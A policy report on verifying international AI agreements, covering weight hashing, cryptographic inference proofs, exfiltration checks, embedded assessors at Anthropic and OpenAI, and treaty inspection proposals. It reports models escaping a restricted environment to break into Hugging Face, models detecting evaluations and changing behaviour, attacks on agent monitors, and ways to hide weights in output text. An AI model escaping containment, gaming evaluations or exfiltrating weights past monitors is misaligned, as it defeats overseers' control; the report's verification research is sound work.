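The simplest evidence is a hash of the file that holds the weights. SHA-256, a common method, produces a fingerprint of 32 bytes, whatever the file's size. The host would deposit this hash, which reveals nothing useful about the weights, with the inspectorate when it declared a model. Inspectors would later hash the file at the site and compare the two. A computer that processes two gigabytes a second could hash a terabyte in just over eight minutes. Nobody has publicly found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is excellent evidence that the file is exactly the declared one.

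The inspectors also need to trust the computer that calculates the hash. A host could rig its own machine to display the deposited hash whatever was on the disk, as the laboratory technicians in FT-34 rigged their instruments. Inspectors can make this harder by asking for random pieces of the file. The host splits the file into a million blocks of one megabyte and hashes each block. It then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains, which it deposits. Later it must produce any block the inspectors name, with the 20 hashes that link the block to the deposit. If the host could not produce 1 per cent of the blocks, 459 random requests would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors would also see 459 megabytes of the model, about 0.05 per cent.

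Hashes are much less useful for finding disguised copies. A tiny change to one weight gives the file a completely different hash, although the model behaves as before. A match with the declared hash also doesn't show that the declaration was honest, because the host could have declared a weaker model and kept a stronger one secret. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, suggests that developers deposit hashes of the training data and of every version saved during training. Inspectors could then check that the file came from the declared run.

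Testing what the model can do is a weaker check. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour.

### Confirming what the service runs

A company could show inspectors the declared file and answer its users with a different model. One safeguard is a certificate, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code a machine is running. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Intel, AMD and Nvidia make chips that support this, and that OpenAI is testing a service based on such technology. A government would have to trust the chip makers, though, and a rival of the United States has little reason to trust American ones. Certificates also don't guarantee that a service is secure.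 Miller describes a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. Afterwards a reseller disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only on this kind of hardware.

A cryptographic proof does not require trusting the hardware. In November 2026 Anthropic and researchers from several universities and companies released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

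The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. To prove a reply, it expresses the model's calculation as equations that all hold only if every step is correct. The verifier checks them at random points, without seeing the weights. Proofs of this kind rely on a fact about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks one of N points at random,

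chance of missing a false equation ≤ d / N

If d is a million and N is 10^37, the chance is at most one in 10^31.

The main obstacle is the computing time required. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a competing system. The table compares the two, although the overhead of each is relative to a different way of running the model. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that a model processes.

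| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
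| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Inspectors could reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only a random sample of past replies. If a provider used a substitute model for one reply in 100, a sample of 500 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one substituted reply. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove 500 requests of 1,024 tokens in less than 80 minutes.

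The proofs are less certain to expose the substitute. Solberg notes that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random sampling usually used to choose between likely tokens, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short.

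FlashProve also proves a simplified version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. On two sets of test text, this version and the 16-bit model ranked different tokens first at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions. At those rates, an honest provider serving the 16-bit model would fail between 34 and 47 of 500 single-token checks, and five more failures caused by a substitute would be hard to distinguish from these. The proofs would be useful only if the provider served its users the simplified version.

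Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices, but its proofs gradually reveal the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs that hide the weights and work on models as companies normally run them. Calibration on five models produced no false rejections in millions of checks. This shows that honest providers would pass, but not how often cheats would fail. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) describes a method that spot-checks the calculation instead, which cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee.

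Software errors are another risk. Anthropic used a proof assistant to verify FlashProve's protocol but, as Pogorelec reports, does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

Even a perfect proof covers only the replies that inspectors ask about. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one use Anthropic suggests is letting regulators make companies serve only approved models. To enforce this, inspectors would also need a record of every reply and a way to know what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

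### Judging the protection

Inspectors could judge how well a host protects its weights by examining who can log in, whether the chips keep the weights encrypted, and how fast data can leave. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends separating the servers that hold a model from those that send finished output to users, so that a thief who controls the model's servers can send out little more than text. It also suggests monitoring network logs, because these servers behave predictably enough for a leak to stand out.

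A thief could still hide the weights in the text by steering the model's random choices. If a service produced a trillion tokens a day and the thief hid one bit in each, a terabyte would leak in eight days. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a way to check whether the model could legitimately have produced a given reply, allowing for normal variation. If such a check limited the thief to a hundredth of a bit per token, the same leak would take more than two years. They tested the check on models with 3 to 30 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones.

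No instrument measures whether model weights are adequately protected, so an agreement would have to set a standard. The host has its own reasons to meet one, because it doesn't want its model stolen. But it will hesitate to show a rival's inspectors exactly how its defences work.

### How quickly a copy can leave

Defences against thieves do not stop the owner from making a copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second moves it in

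8 × 10^12 bits / 10^11 bits per second = 80 seconds

The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable for challenge inspections can allow 120 hours between naming a site and entering it. In that time, a link of about 100 gigabits a second could send a model we

ights file of about one terabyte 5,400 times, and a household connection of 19 megabits a second could send it once. Checks on departing vehicles would miss a transfer over the network, as well as a memory card carried out on foot.

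Shorter notice would barely help, because even with only 12 hours the host would need a connection of about 185 megabits a second, which many offices have. The evidence therefore has to come from equipment that was already recording when the host learned of the inspection.

Storage systems can log each time someone reads a file. If a host sends inspectors a hash of each hour's entries at the time, they can detect later edits to the logs. The host could still omit an entry before computing the hash.

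Recorders on the site's external network links would provide a separate check on whether weights had been sent out. A one-terabyte transfer would stand out at a site that normally sends 50 gigabytes a day, but not at one that sends 100 terabytes. At the busier site, inspectors would have to spot-check the traffic, as they would with the proposed network gateway. They would struggle to tell stolen weights from a customer's backup if both were encrypted, because encrypted files look like random data. The host would have to supply the key or explain why it couldn't.

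An agreement could also impose a freeze as soon as the host receives notice. The host would have to stop deleting logs, changing software and moving disks, and would have to limit outgoing traffic. At one megabit a second, only 54 gigabytes could leave in 120 hours, about a twentieth of the file. But the limit would cut off most of a commercial service's users for five days, and companies would resist that strongly. Inspectors could enforce the limit only where recorders were already in place, so they could not enforce it at undeclared sites.

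### Why one site cannot prove that no other copy exists

Copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged, so inspectors would find nothing missing at the declared site. They could search every disk there and still not know whether a copy exists elsewhere.

Inspectors can verify that a particular machine no longer holds model weights. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* includes proof of secure erasure among the supporting technologies that some verification schemes need. In a simple version, inspectors fill all of a machine's memory with random data, then run tests that it can pass only if it still holds all of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so no room remains for the weights. The method covers only the memory that inspectors know about, so it would miss a copy of the weights on a hidden disk.

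Finding a hidden copy while it is running is not much easier. Eight H200 chips fit in one server and together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the example model. A state would need a large data centre to run the copy for millions of users, but not to run it for a small team of weapons designers or hackers.

The best available evidence against a hidden copy is a complete history of the file. If recorders had covered every link and disk since training began, inspectors could be fairly confident that no copy had left. A model that already existed when the agreement took effect would have no such history, and its owner could not create one afterwards.

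### Examining weights without taking them

An inspector who can read the weights can also steal them, so designers try to limit how much information leaves the examination. If each test gives only a yes or no, a thousand tests reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes of a terabyte file. Even a few answers could be sensitive if they concerned something such as the model's skill at cyber attacks, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance.

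A secure room, where inspectors bring in no devices and take nothing out, would protect the weights, but the two sides would still have to decide whose computer runs the tests. The host could rig its own machine to give false results, and the inspectors could build theirs to keep a copy of the weights. Britain and Norway addressed the same problem in warhead inspections with a device that showed only a red or green light.

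*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that each side rely on its own computers inside an enclosure with no outside connection. The computers all run the same test, and the enclosure cross-checks the results before releasing an answer in a form both sides have agreed to. Sensors monitor for radio or sound signals that could carry data out, and the system wipes its memory. If the results disagree, the cause could be cheating, a software error or a stray fault in a chip. The draft therefore calls for an agreed procedure that ends by attributing each mismatch to error or malice.

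Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose using a whole data centre, verified by both sides, only for confidential checks. They think states could not verify rules on data centre computation with today's equipment, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also wrote that somebody still had to build small clusters that both sides could physically secure.

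| Method | Claim it helps to test | What developers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file | The file is the declared model | In everyday use |
| Hardware certificates | The service runs the declared model | In commercial use, but dependent on the chip makers |
| Cryptographic proofs | The service runs the declared model | Prototypes on models of up to 400 billion weights |
| Checks for weights hidden in replies | The host protects the file | Tests on models of up to 30 billion weights |
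| Jointly controlled computers | Any claim that requires reading the weights | Proposals and designs |

### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

Rost attributes much of the strength of nuclear safeguards to physical evidence, since inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of material. Model weights are easier to verify in one respect, because a hash identifies a file exactly, whereas measurement error can leave several kilograms of uranium in doubt at a large plant.

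Inspectors can't account for model weights by quantity, as they can for nuclear material. If a state diverts uranium, inspectors can look for the shortfall by weighing what remains, but a state can copy model weights any number of times without reducing the original stock. Plutonium production leaves bulky waste, and handling uranium leaves particles that can survive a facility's refurbishment. Copying a file may leave only log entries, which the host controls unless inspectors have secured them. Weights are also much easier to destroy, though a host that erased a model in secret would struggle to prove it, as Iraq did after secretly destroying banned weapons.

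Experience with nuclear inspections is more relevant to limiting new training runs than to confining models that already exist. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, much as making bomb material takes centrifuges or a reactor, and inspectors can look for this equipment. To verify that existing models stay confined, they would have to rely mostly on the host's assurances.

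## Outside assessors inside AI companies

In 2026 AI companies began letting outsiders examine how they build and use their models, providing the first practical evidence of what inspectors of AI development can find out. All the known visits depended on the company's consent, and most of the visitors came from research organisations, not governments. Some visitors are now embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents.

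Evaluators used to work mainly from outside the company, giving a model test questions and tasks shortly before release. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The paper's main example was an incident in which models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

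### The first visits

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such assessment to March 2026. One employee of METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety research group, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses, according to METR.

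Both companies had invited the attack. The results show that a small team can find real faults in a few weeks when the host wants to know about them, but the detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many faults the testers missed.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was harder. METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days, but they could not query the model involved or get direct access to data from the relevant infrastructure. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A chemical weapons challenge inspection would normally be even shorter, and the host would not want the inspectors there.

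### METR's access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team such as METR ongoing "employee-like access", and compared this to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. The following month Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the access had begun. Six METR employees work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can make them remove certain sensitive information.

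Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, where they held some 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge for the analysis.

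METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the evidence and could decline individual requests or redact anything that was not already public. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. An inspector with a legal right to the records could have insisted on that check, whereas METR could only disclose that Anthropic had dropped it.

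### A faster pace than the company had reported

METR's main measurement used an index that combines scores from many tests of AI ability. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast as they had since March 2024, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4.

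After also considering the internal evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

A doubling in the rate of progress matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

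In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated from figures in the private one that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

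METR published both documents on 5 November. Anthropic had just told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The sequence does not prove that METR caused the company to change its position.

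The episode does show that a host can consent to an inspection and still receive public criticism. The finding about speed was only mildly unwelcome, since Amodei had already warned that AI was increasingly building its successors. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The criticism of the risk report is stronger evidence, because METR compared what the company had told the public with what it had written privately. METR had also influenced Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February. In May METR (2026) issued an original and an updated review of that report, and expected the company to revise the public text to match the update.

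### Evidence that only METR saw

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information was redacted because it could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

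Redaction had mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the redacted information METR had was important to its conclusions. The later study examined how fast a company was progressing and why, which is much closer to the information needed to verify an agreement to slow AI development, and also to what a competitor would most like to learn.

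One dispute shows what outsiders lost. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration was under half, not 80 per cent. He uses a simple model in which

rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Doubling the rate through labour alone, including work done by AI, would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If the company also doubled the computing power it used for experiments, labour would only need to double. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers had become more productive would buy more computing power to test their ideas. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing power used for research. Anthropic's records could help settle the question, but readers of the public report have to choose between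 METR's judgement and Tadepalli's assumptions.

The public's confidence in the result therefore depends on its confidence in METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also disclosed that one member of the acceleration team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

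These ties are a good reason to doubt that METR could act as a regulator, but they don't show that its conclusion was wrong. METR also published criticism knowing that it might lose future access as a result. A second team with different funders and the same access could test METR's reading of the evidence without making the evidence public.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

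Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member involved, sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. It can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's management but still part of the host.

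Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone could detect this. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

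METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

| Assessor and host | Subject | Access | Main restriction |
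|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Pace of AI research, and risk reports | Internal data and staff; employee-like since October | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Attempts by models to undermine controls | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Employees' statements need confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model and records from that run | Nothing outside the chosen run |
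| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | A handful of models and selected tests | No results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Internals of models | Findings go mainly to OpenAI staff |

A company that disliked a report could let a six-week or four-month agreement lapse without having to expel anybody. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while hoping to be invited back.

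Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that a hacker could exploit, but it would be a poor rule for an arms control agreement, because a state could use the time to remove the evidence. A promise to fix a problem also doesn't verify that it was fixed. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the monitoring weaknesses that affected its working systems, but that METR has not verified this.

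### Whether employees can speak freely

Access to files is of limited use if assessors don't know which ones to request, and employees can tell them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, who complains that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

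OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its demand for confirmation is partly reasonable, because an employee's offhand remark may be wrong. But the rules give a worried employee no private way to approach Apollo.

Employees had a recent reason for caution. On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting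 its own interests before safety.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not establish which account is right, and a company may have good grounds to punish a real leak even if the recipient is an approved assessor. Whichever account is right, other employees could be similarly afraid to report violations unless they know exactly what they may disclose. In the earlier example of 287 insiders, if fear of dismissal cut each person's chance of reporting a violation from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report would fall from 94 to 25 per cent.

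### What contracts and laws could add

Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would address many of these problems. Assessors would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the host would have to give a reason for each refusal. The assessors would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The host could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the assessors would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious disputes would go to the company's board and, if that failed, to a government body.

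METR's arrangement at Anthropic meets several of these standards, while OpenAI's short pilots meet fewer. But an assessor can continue only if the company is willing to renew the contract. Krawec makes the same point about voluntary reporting by AI developers. She contrasts such reporting with a public database of open sources, which would not need anyone's consent.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. A company that chose a weak auditor or showed it very little would at most be breaking a promise.

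Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified outside evaluators test their models. Under both rules, the company still hires the outside assessors.

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if those are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model and its source code. A provider that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

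This resembles the IAEA's special inspection, which also begins when the inspectorate finds its information inadequate. But Article 92 covers access to a model, not placing a team in the company's offices, and it may not cover models that a company never offers in Europe. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers only since August 2026, so there has been little time to test them. The assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI did not result from such a demand.

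Charnock and colleagues cite a US federal rule that requires nuclear power station operators to give resident inspectors office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. An operator cannot end the arrangement over a report it dislikes, and it needs its government licence to stay in business. No international body has comparable power over the United States or China.

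### A host with a programme to hide

Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded assessors could one day check whether companies are keeping promises to slow down. The arrangements so far offer some support for this, since METR obtained a rough measure of pace from records and interviews. But Anthropic had publicly asked for such scrutiny, and METR took data from a company that was, as far as anyone knows, trying to give an honest account. None of the assessors was searching for a secret project. A state that wanted to hide one could put it in another building with different staff and let assessors work freely in the declared laboratory. The Soviet Union concealed work at Biopreparat in a similar way for a time, even though its visitors were already suspicious.

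The host company could also trust the assessors with its secrets. Anthropic let METR see evidence that it would not show its competitors, then kept that evidence out of the published report. Redaction would not protect such evidence from an inspector who worked for a rival government, because the inspector would already have seen it. Even a neutral assessor could become a target for spies. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

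The United States would therefore be unlikely to let Chinese inspectors see what METR saw at Anthropic, and China would have the same reason to refuse American inspectors. Inspectors from either country would probably have less evidence than METR had for judging the pace of research. Even with a cooperative host and eleven weeks of access, METR could not confidently tell whether the pace was 1.3 times or three times the old one.

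## Proposed inspection rules for AI, tested against the record

A company can end an assessor's contract, but a treaty could oblige it to keep admitting inspectors. Several groups have proposed how such a treaty might work. One has drafted clauses with deadlines and voting rules, while others describe the monitoring but leave most questions about access to negotiators.

### What the proposals contain

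The most complete text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than several well-known 2025 models needed. States would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared building and accept continuous monitoring there. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either country's inspectors could withhold it.

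Under Article X, which covers suspected sites, any party may request a challenge inspection based on "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The request goes to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council must approve the inspection "by consensus". If it does, the host must give access within 24 hours. Officials from a party may meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site, including the pedestrians and private cars that the chemical weapons rules exempt. Each country would receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

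The short deadline would make large sites harder to empty. With five days' notice, a host could clear 10,000 chips by removing about ten servers an hour, but with 24 hours it would have to remove about 52 an hour. To clear 1,000 chips in 24 hours, it would still need to remove only about five servers an hour, and it could send out a one-terabyte file of model weights in that time over a connection of 93 megabits a second. If a government first raised its concern through the draft's dispute procedure, the host would also get up to five days' warning, because the accused state has that long to reply.

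A greater weakness is that the United States and China, the two countries with most reason to suspect each other, could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention the host has no vote and only a three-quarters majority can stop an inspection. The draft also requires the host to approve the inspectors, although the secretariat would help keep lists of acceptable ones. A country without a Council seat would have to accept an inspection once the United States and China agreed on it.

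*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies more on mutual vulnerability. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries would declare their computing infrastructure and pause new training runs, probably by verifying that chips were running only existing models. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* says that rival powers would install monitoring devices in each other's facilities, and that each side's newest computers would be on territory the other could reach, so a country that broke the agreement would risk losing them.

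The plan offers much less on how governments would settle a dispute before destroying anything. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode in which American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other before agreeing to ban it. One of the plan's authors replied that even an agreement with so little structure would be better than the present situation. That may be true of transparency, but a government that suspected a particular building would still have no agreed way to get inside.

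*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection". The United States and China would station inspectors permanently inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records. Neither country would need grounds for suspicion to start an inspection, because its inspectors would already be there. If either country refused or revoked access, the other could respond with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs.

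Two other proposals focus on verification methods. Baker and colleagues describe six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, but the three technical ones still need substantial research. If each layer independently caught half of all violations, the six together would catch 98 per cent. But the chip features, taps, sensors and interviews all require the host's cooperation. If the host withdrew it from all four, whistleblowers and intelligence would together catch 75 per cent on the same assumption.

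Harack and colleagues suggest that research and policy changes made now could make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security risk. They expect detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons, to face severe political difficulty. They also describe a data centre that both sides have verified and that is used only for confidential checks. This would reduce what inspectors had to see at the host's own sites, but it could not check computations that the host never submitted.

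Leklem and Maheshwari, who took part in the Alva Myrdal Centre's research sprint, propose a new international organisation with three layers of verification. The first would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services. The second would consist of on-site visits, made routinely, after anomalies or at a state's request. The third would be a right of challenge with "automatic compute-anomaly triggers that bypass the state-accusation bottleneck". They leave the calibration of the triggers and the rules of access for later work.

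| Proposal | What starts an inspection | Who decides | What the host may refuse | What follows refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, challenge inspection | Credible information | All Council members, at first the United States and China | Council members can veto the visit; any host can reject an inspector | Dispute procedure, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Plan A | Monitoring is continuous | Governments, by bargaining | No agreed procedure | Threatened destruction of computing power |
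| Choussat and Khoja | Inspectors are always present | The two governments, by agreement | It can revoke access altogether | Export controls or sabotage |
| Leklem and Maheshwari | An anomaly, a state's request or a routine schedule | Automatic after an anomaly | Left open | Left open |

### Turning a limit into an allowance

The draft by Scher and colleagues permits up to 20 inspections a year, close to New START's 18. The United States and Russia used all their New START inspections and never had to give a reason. Under the draft, each inspection requires a suspicion and the Council's approval. If the draft provided an allowance like New START's instead, an inspection would no longer imply an accusation, and most of the embarrassment of finding nothing would disappear.

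An annual allowance of inspections would be of little use for catching a training run in progress. Suppose a country has 100 declared data centres, and a forbidden run lasts 29 days at one of them. If inspectors choose the site and date of each visit at random, 20 visits a year have only a 1.6 per cent chance of reaching that site during the run. Inspectors would be more likely to find a hidden data centre that exists all year, provided intelligence has already narrowed the possible buildings to a few dozen.

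Governments might also refuse to extend the allowance to undeclared sites, as Washington and Moscow did in their missile treaties. An American government that wanted to inspect any 20 sites it chose in China would have to let Chinese inspectors choose 20 in the United States, perhaps including a military data centre. Managed access could make this more acceptable, but only if the two sides had agreed what a host must still show inspectors when it covers a rack of chips.

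Russia's suspension of New START shows another limit of quotas, which make inspections routine while both governments want the agreement but don't help preserve it once one government no longer wants it.

### Can an alarm replace an accusation?

Leklem and Maheshwari want automatic triggers because they think states do not request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. The record offers only limited support for this explanation. Syria's allies on the OPCW's Executive Council had far too few votes to stop an inspection, though Russia could block penalties against Syria in the Security Council. Automatic triggers would do more to address the other reasons states hold back, because a government would not have to reveal an intelligence source, appear hostile or take the blame for a visit that found nothing.

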